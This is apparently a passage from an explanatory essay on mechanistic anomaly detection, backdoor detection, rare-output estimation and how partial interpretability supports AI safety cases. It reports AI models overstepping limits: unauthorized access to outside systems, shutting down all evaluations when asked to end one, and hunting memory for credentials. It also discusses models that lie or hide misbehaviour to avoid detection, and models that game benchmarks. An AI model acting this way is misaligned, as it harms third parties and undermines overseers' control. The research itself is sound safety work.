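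1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault.
2. Explain, from the model's weights, why it predicts a diamond on camera in those cases.
3. For a new case with the same prediction, check whether that explanation accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, flag the case.

Suppose a model predicts that cameras will show a diamond, and the explanation is that the model represents a stable object reflecting light into the cameras. If the model instead predicts that a thief will feed the cameras a false image, it still predicts a picture of a diamond, but the explanation no longer applies.

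In practice, a prediction can have several causes, and a few cases of tampering may have slipped into the trusted data. ARC therefore assumes that bad causes account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of those cases. In the simplest version, each cause $k$ produces a separate share $p_k$ of the cases. A set of causes $S$ is "plausibly good" if

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k p_k$$

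The method flags a new case if any plausibly good set fails to account for it. Take $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and two possible sets of trusted data:

| Why the diamond appears on camera | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 98.7% |
| A guard stops the thief | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Somebody tampers with the cameras | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With the first dataset, the top two causes together cover 99.5% of the cases. This set passes the 99% threshold without including tampering, so the method flags tampering. No set without the guard reaches 99%, so the method accepts cases in which a guard stops the thief. With the second dataset, "nobody tries" and "somebody tampers" together cover 99.2%, so the method also flags cases in which a guard stops the thief, although the diamond is safe.

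This false alarm is a serious problem for a capable system, because a clever new defence is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear on camera. ARC tentatively proposes adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A good defence affects both sensors through a single cause, the diamond's safety, while a thief has to tamper with each sensor separately.

### When one explanation covers both good and bad cases

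One objection is that the explanation from the trusted cases may also account for the bad ones. For example, a model might check before every answer whether honesty serves its goals. During training honesty always does, so the model answers honestly. Later honesty stops serving those goals, and the model lies. A critic can say that the same explanation covers both the honest answers and the lies, since the model was pursuing the same goals throughout.

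The method can still flag a case that a broad explanation covers if a narrower explanation fits the trusted data equally well but does not cover that case. In this example, the narrower explanation replaces the question about honesty with a fixed "yes". It accounts for every trusted answer but not for the lie, so the method flags the lie.

This reply works only if the explanation has a separate part that researchers can hold fixed. If the model's internal concept of "the same diamond" has always included perfect replicas, there may be no narrower explanation that fits the trusted cases and excludes a replica. There must also be limits on how researchers can divide an explanation. ARC notes that its method fails if a partial explanation can include or exclude individual cases at will, which is the same problem as saving a hypothesis by listing exceptions.

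Settling the dispute requires an exact definition of an explanation and a way to find one for a large model. ARC had neither when it made the proposal. Most experiments have instead used statistical measures of what is normal inside a model.

### Detecting a second way of answering

Researchers at EleutherAI tested such measures on "quirky" language models, which they had fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. They built each detector using only easy questions that mentioned Alice, then scored how well it separated Bob's prompts from Alice's on hard questions.

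The first experiments, in 2023, gave an average AUC of 0.95, but a detector could have succeeded just by checking whether the name "Alice" was missing. The researchers therefore used many names for each role and tested the detectors on names not in the trusted data. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports that this made several tasks harder.

One of the main detectors measures how far an activation vector $a$ is from the trusted average $\mu$:

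$$D(a)^2 = (a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how trusted activations vary, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where they vary little. With the new names, this detector had an average AUC of 0.87 on Mistral 7B. A detector that could also use the unlabelled test prompts reached 0.94, but access to those prompts makes the problem easier than catching an anomaly the first time it occurs.

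Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) extended the tests to Llama 3.1 8B in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The table gives the average and best AUC across their detectors on three tasks.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Comparing a city's population with a number | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
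| Judging sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked for every model and task. Some of the detectors' low scores on Llama for other tasks are uninformative because Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was nothing to detect. The detectors also did poorly on population and sentiment, where Llama did learn the difference.

Nearly the same cases were hard for detectors that used sparse autoencoder features as for those that used raw activations, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. Detectors generally succeeded when the activations for Alice's and Bob's prompts were far apart and failed when they were close together. A model can answer in a different way without its activations changing much, so the distance between activations is not enough to reliably detect the difference.

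The detectors may also have failed to distinguish new kinds of questions from new ways of answering them. In a set of science questions, over 99% of the easy trusted examples had the answer "true", while over 99% of the hard test examples had the answer "false". The best detector for Mistral scored only 0.642 on this set. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI found that the distance measure detected adversarial images, which attackers alter to fool a classifier, with an AUC of about 0.8. The measure did no better than chance on a classifier that had been made resistant to such images.

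### Changing the weights instead of comparing activations

An attacker can also train a model so that its activations look normal while it misbehaves. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid this weakness by asking whether a new answer depends on the same weights as trusted ones. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how each change affects the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to an answer. The score for a new input $x$ is

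$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big]$$

where $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ are trusted examples, $\hat{y}$ is the model's own answer to $x$, and $\ell$ is the loss with weights $w$. If the losses rise and fall together, the answers probably rely on the same mechanism. A low score marks an anomaly. For images, the method averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest.

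Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a checkerboard pattern in the corner of a photograph. Across seven attacks on four image datasets, their method's average benchmark score was 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor they tried, including some designed to defeat detectors that use activations.

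They explain the result by arguing that a backdoor has to stay hidden. If it relied on weights that matter for ordinary answers, adding it would disturb those answers and people might notice. A hidden backdoor should therefore depend mostly on weight changes that have little effect on ordinary answers. This argument doesn't cover harmful behaviour that uses the same mechanism as ordinary behaviour.

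### Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar mechanisms

Whether an input is unusual doesn't determine whether it activates an unusual mechanism. ARC's proposal is meant to detect unusual mechanisms, whatever the input looks like.

The quirky models are an example of an unfamiliar mechanism on a familiar input. An addition problem with Bob's name in it is an ordinary addition problem, and Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. When it does, you can't tell from the question or the answer that the model used a different method. On Mistral, the distance measure separated Bob's prompts from Alice's about as well when their answers agreed (an AUC of 0.828) as when they differed (0.790), so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers.

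The long nested list is an example of the reverse. It is far longer than usual, but the bracket-counting circuit averages and compares exactly as it does on short lists, which is why it gives the wrong answer. A perfect detector of unfamiliar mechanisms would not flag this input, because the explanation still applies and predicts the mistake.

Some backdoors may work in the same way. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies the Gaperon models, whose developers trained them with harmless triggers for safety research. It argues that a backdoor learned during pre-training may use the model's normal circuits instead of creating its own, in which case detectors that look for unusual activations could miss it. To find such triggers, researchers would need to understand the normal circuit well enough to work out which inputs make it produce the harmful output, as Gao and colleagues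 did with brackets.

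## What a partial explanation supports in a safety argument

When developers decide whether a model is safe enough to release, any explanation they can cite will cover only part of the model's behavior. Whether that explanation helps depends on what they want to conclude from it.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose researchers find a feature that is active when a model conceals something from its user. They could make four claims about it, each harder to support than the last.

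| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model has a feature that tracks concealment | Tests on a few prompts, with controls |
| Prediction | On coding tasks, the feature is active in 95% of cases of concealment | New coding tasks, including the worst cases |
| Control | On coding tasks, suppressing the feature reduces concealment | Interventions on new coding tasks, with checks for backups and side effects |
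| Exclusion | The model never conceals anything unless the feature is active | A limit on what every other part of the model can do, on every input |

If all four claims are true of a model, adding a branch that hides a file whenever the prompt contains a particular 20-word phrase would make only the exclusion claim false. The branch doesn't use the feature, so the feature would still exist and still predict concealment on coding tasks, and suppressing it would still help. No tester would type the phrase by chance. To defend the exclusion claim, researchers would have to show that the parts of the model they haven't explained can't produce concealment.

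The prediction claim doesn't need such a bound because it is about a rate. When researchers compare a hypothesis with the model's behaviour on a random sample, the results already include any effect of the remainder on that sample. But a claim that the prediction holds for every coding task is an exclusion claim about coding tasks. Compact proofs support claims of this kind for very small networks by assuming that the remainder has the worst possible effect.

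### The usual argument and its premises

A developer who offers a partial explanation as evidence of safety usually relies on four premises:

1. The explanation holds on the tested inputs.
2. The mechanism it describes is harmless.
3. Deployment resembles the tests.
4. Inputs that the explanation doesn't cover are rare, or somebody is watching for them.

Let $a$ be the probability that a request is covered by the explanation and still leads to harm, $r$ the share of requests that it doesn't cover, and $w$ the chance that monitoring stops the harm from one of those. In the worst case, every uncovered request would do harm, so

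$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le a + r(1-w)$$

Premises 1 and 2 keep $a$ small, and premise 4 keeps $r(1-w)$ small. Premise 3 lets the developer estimate these numbers from tests.

Tests can support the premise that the explanation holds, but the number of tests limits how strong that support is. After 10,000 independent prompts without an exception, the true exception rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

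The premise that the mechanism is harmless needs its own evidence, because an explanation can correctly describe a mechanism that causes problems. The bracket-counting circuit, for example, gave wrong answers by doing exactly what researchers said it did. Labels can also mislead people about which mechanisms to worry about. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card (the developer's published testing report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes experiments on the model's reckless actions in which researchers strengthened directions in its activations that correspond to emotions and character traits. Strengthening "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act more destructively, while strengthening frustration, paranoia and caution had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared before destructive actions when nobody had intervened.

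Two sets of incidents in 2026 are relevant to the assumption that deployment resembles the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. In the second set, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

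Both sets of tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models, so 21% is not an estimate for ordinary use. But the incidents show that the same action can be harmless in a simulation and harmful outside it. Even if an explanation had predicted every action correctly, the testers could not have used it to tell whether they were running a simulation. The premise also fails if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently in it.

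The last premise is that exceptions are rare or monitored. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth because the search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, so a better detector would not have helped. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

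A larger gap in coverage appeared on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought it very unlikely that this had raised real-world risk. But it also concluded that other unknown gaps were now more likely, and it changed its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

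Gaps like these matter because developers often rely on having several chances to notice a problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many of them where monitoring is in place, and that the company would notice at least one. Suppose there are five attempts and each has an 80% chance of being noticed. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five go unnoticed is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. But if there is a 10% chance that all five happen on an unmonitored platform, that probability rises to about 10%.

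### One exception in 10,000 requests

Suppose an explanation covers all but 1 in 10,000 requests. Over a billion requests, the number it doesn't cover is

$$10^9 \times 10^{-4} = 100{,}000$$

Most of these 100,000 requests will probably be harmless. If one in 1,000 would cause harm, 100 are harmful, and monitoring that stops 99% of those lets one through.

The requirement is much stricter for harm that must not happen even once. To keep the chance of at least one such event in a billion requests below 1%, the probability per request must be below about $10^{-11}$. Showing this by sampling alone would take about 300 billion tests without a failure.

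These calculations treat requests as random draws from a fixed distribution, but users choose what they ask. If somebody publishes a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, and 1,000 people each use it 100 times, the model receives 100,000 harmful requests, whether the prompt's probability in ordinary traffic was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a trillion. The rate in ordinary traffic measures how often people run into an exception by accident, and is weak evidence of how hard it is to find on purpose.

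A model working as an agent also influences its own inputs, because the result of each action becomes part of the next prompt. If a task takes 200 steps and each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of falling outside the explanation's scope, about 2% of tasks will fall outside it at least once. In practice, the steps are not independent. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. An agent that keeps trying new approaches after a failure is likely to reach situations that testers never covered, and a model with harmful goals could seek them out.

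Exceptions can also coincide with high stakes. Anthropic expects it to be rare but possible that the contexts which reliably trigger a rare misaligned action are also good opportunities for it to have a large effect. The risk depends on how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 triggers the misaligned action and 1 in a million offers an opportunity for serious harm. If the two are independent, they will occur together in an average of 0.1 requests per billion. If the rates stay the same but every such opportunity triggers the action, they will occur together in an average of 1,000 requests per billion.

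### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Low-probability estimation is an attempt to measure rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem as estimating

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

where $M$ is the model, $\mathcal{D}$ is a precisely specified distribution of inputs, and $C$ equals 1 when the output has the property of interest.

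Their experiments estimated how often a particular token had the highest logit at the end of a prompt, using transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew prompts from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or words from Python code, with each token drawn independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ prompts, about 4.3 billion, and chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could then use only $2^{16}$ runs, or 65,536. With so few runs, random sampling would usually never produce the target token and would estimate its probability as zero.

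One family of methods, importance sampling, samples inputs that produce the target more often and then gives them less weight to correct for this. Suppose a target has a probability of one in a million. Researchers sample from a different distribution that makes the relevant prompts 100,000 times as likely, so the target appears in 10% of samples. They count each appearance as 1/100,000, which gives the original probability, $0.1 \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-6}$. Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing the new distribution. One uses gradients to favour individual tokens that raise the target's logit. The other changes prompts one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that jointly raise the logit.

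The second family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such an input. Its main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, runs the model on $n$ ordinary prompts, takes the activations just before the final matrix, and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, giving $n^2$ artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target.

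Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual in 1 of 10,000 prompts. If the parts are independent, the true probability is $10^{-8}$, so a sample of 65,536 prompts will almost certainly not include an example. But on average, about 6.6 of the prompts will have an unusual first part and about 6.6 will have an unusual second part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, of which about 43 produce the target, so the estimated probability is also $10^{-8}$. The estimate is wrong if the unusual parts tend to occur together or to exclude each other.

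Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than the decomposition in these experiments. The gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, where tokens probably interact more. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when the triggering inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. In theory, a model can contain hidden triggers that are infeasible to find.

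*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines why these estimates are fragile. Importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. The decomposition avoids zeros, but it tends to overestimate rare events because the parts it recombines are uncorrelated without being fully independent.

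Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with probability $10^{-8}$ could be split into eight steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. The method starts from typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the event, varies them and repeats.

| Method | Needs to find a triggering input | Main weakness |
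|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Yes | Returns zero if the search fails |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | No | Assumes the two parts are independent |
| Splitting into steps | No | Depends on a fitted model of typical activations |

The best choice depends on which errors cost more. Wu and Hilton score an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. Parulekar and Liu found that the decomposition could score better under this kind of measure because it mostly erred on the cautious side, giving estimates that were too high. When they penalized both kinds of error about equally, their own method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and almost tied on the two-layer model. A developer checking for catastrophic behaviour would reasonably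 prefer the cautious errors.

None of these methods produces a guaranteed bound, and each estimate applies only to the distribution researchers specify. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment. This could turn a rate into a claim about the worst case, because if every such input has a probability of at least $\delta$ and the total probability of harm is below $\delta$, then no such input causes harm.

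The difficulty is that $\delta$ can be extremely small. It is about $10^{-140}$ for 30-token prompts drawn uniformly from the 48,262-token vocabulary used in these experiments, while the smallest probabilities tested there were around $10^{-9}$. A trigger that works in many different prompts would be easier to detect, but a single secret phrase could be far too rare to detect. The target behaviour was also a single token, which a developer could filter out, while the harms that matter usually involve long outputs or a series of actions.

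### The dispute over partial interpretability

Some alignment researchers think that nearly all the value of an interpretability method lies in a guarantee that it has missed nothing, mainly because developers can end up selecting for flaws the method misses, even without training a model against it. Suppose every design a developer tries has one dangerous flaw, and a tool detects nine out of ten such flaws. If the developer keeps trying designs until the tool finds nothing, a design will pass after ten attempts on average, and its flaw will be one that the tool can't detect.

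The argument is right about exclusion claims, but it undervalues partial explanations in general. If half of the designs are safe and the tool raises no false alarms, 91% of the designs that pass are safe, up from half before screening. The explanation of the bracket-counting circuit also predicted two kinds of mistake, although it covered only one small task.

Selection remains a serious problem in practice because developers rarely know what share of their designs is safe or how much their training has already adapted to their tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether models score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to game the benchmarks.

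Another view is that exact explanations of limited domains are enough for debugging. Engineers can prove that one routine in a web browser handles memory safely, even though they can't prove that the browser will never crash. Similarly, researchers might trace a failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism, and prove that the failure can't recur on a precisely defined set of inputs. The proof only has to bound the effect of the unexplained part of the network on inputs in that set.

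A partial explanation works best in a safety argument when a separate program can reject any input outside the set for which the explanation holds. This is possible for a system that accepts only sums of three numbers, but not for an assistant that accepts any text, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful request in ordinary language. A proof about one of the assistant's routines can still be valuable, as long as nobody presents it as a proof about the whole assistant.

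Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the guide to activation patching, sees interpretability as one layer of evidence among several. He favours methods that prove useful on real models, even when they rest on partial understanding. Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defends the more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He expects deeper understanding to carry over better when models change.

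How much another safety check adds depends on whether it misses the same dangerous models as the others. Suppose testing misses 10% of dangerous models and monitoring misses 10% of those, so 1% escape both. An interpretability method that catches half of the remaining models reduces the share that escape to 0.5%. If it catches only models that testing already catches, the share stays at 1%.

The second case is a real danger because researchers usually look for circuits on the same kinds of prompt that they use for tests. The hand-found IOI circuit explained GPT-2 small's behavior poorly on the prompts that the model gets wrong, which a safety team would most want to understand. Nanda's position is the most useful of these for a developer who must decide now, but it requires evidence that the layers fail on different inputs, which developers seldom collect.

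### How Anthropic uses internal evidence

Anthropic's reports on Mythos Preview use internal evidence mainly to explain misbehaviour that people had already noticed. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same notes on the system card, lists several episodes. In one, somebody asked the model to end a specific evaluation, and it shut down every evaluation for every user. In others, it searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials. During such episodes, researchers found activity in the model's internal features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation.

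Those findings support the claim that the features exist. The experiments that strengthened emotions and character traits also support the claim that the features control behavior, since changing a direction changed how often the model acted destructively. Neither result rules out destructive actions through other mechanisms.

When Anthropic turns to whether the model might have harmful goals that nobody has noticed, it relies mostly on other evidence. The April update combines two assessments: how likely Mythos Preview is to attempt a harmful action, and how likely such an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. For the likelihood of an attempt, it draws on five main sources:

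- an audit of the model's alignment
- a trial of the model inside the company
- checks on training data and environments
- experience with earlier models
- tests of the model's ability to act covertly

Anthropic argues that its earlier models couldn't have hidden consistent harmful goals across so much use, so the lack of warning signs is evidence that they had none. It adds that it is "further reassured by the limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models. In the contents of its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists exploratory interpretability as one of several items supporting the claim that the model couldn't undermine its alignment assessment. In both reports, the argument would be weaker without the interpretability evidence but would still have its main supports.

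In the April update, Anthropic is fairly open about what this leaves unexplained. Harmful patterns could survive from early training, or emerge from data that looks harmless one example at a time, and Anthropic accepts that it is hard to be sure later training has suppressed them all in every situation. It expects any such patterns to be inconsistent and not strategic, so they are unlikely to cause severe harm at current capability levels. It also describes a case that ordinary use could not reveal, in which a model avoids all noticeable misbehaviour for months because it can't risk being caught. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, but the argument depends on their limited ability to hide.

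Three days after publication, Anthropic amended the update to clarify that some of its conclusions concern failures similar to those it had already identified, "not all future alignment risks". The original wording could have led readers to think that a claim about known failures also ruled out other kinds. Researchers make the same kind of correction when they add a scope to a mechanistic hypothesis.

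The August *Risk Report* is structured more formally, around eight claims about misalignment, none of which is about internal mechanisms. The central claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It is central because the absence of observed misbehaviour is evidence of safety only if a model couldn't have hidden it. Another claim is that the expected harm from unknown, severe, "context-dependent" misalignment is low. Such misalignment appears only on some inputs, just as a partial explanation fails only on some inputs. The report supports this claim with weaker versions of its arguments about misalignment that appears everywhere, and by arguing that current models would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe.

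Anthropic lists these limitations: models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, they might recognise tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Each would weaken several claims, because most of the arguments depend on misbehaviour being visible in tests or in use.

### METR's reviews

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of these reports. In the first, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, and that the same assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR disagreed mainly about misaligned reasoning that the evaluations might miss.

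METR reviewed only the misalignment section of the August 2026 report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

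These conclusions are about capabilities, safeguards, training and monitoring, not interpretability. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions during publication.

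A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities can support a low estimate of risk without explaining how the model works. But this argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and an explanation of one mechanism can't replace it unless researchers can also bound what the model's other mechanisms might do.
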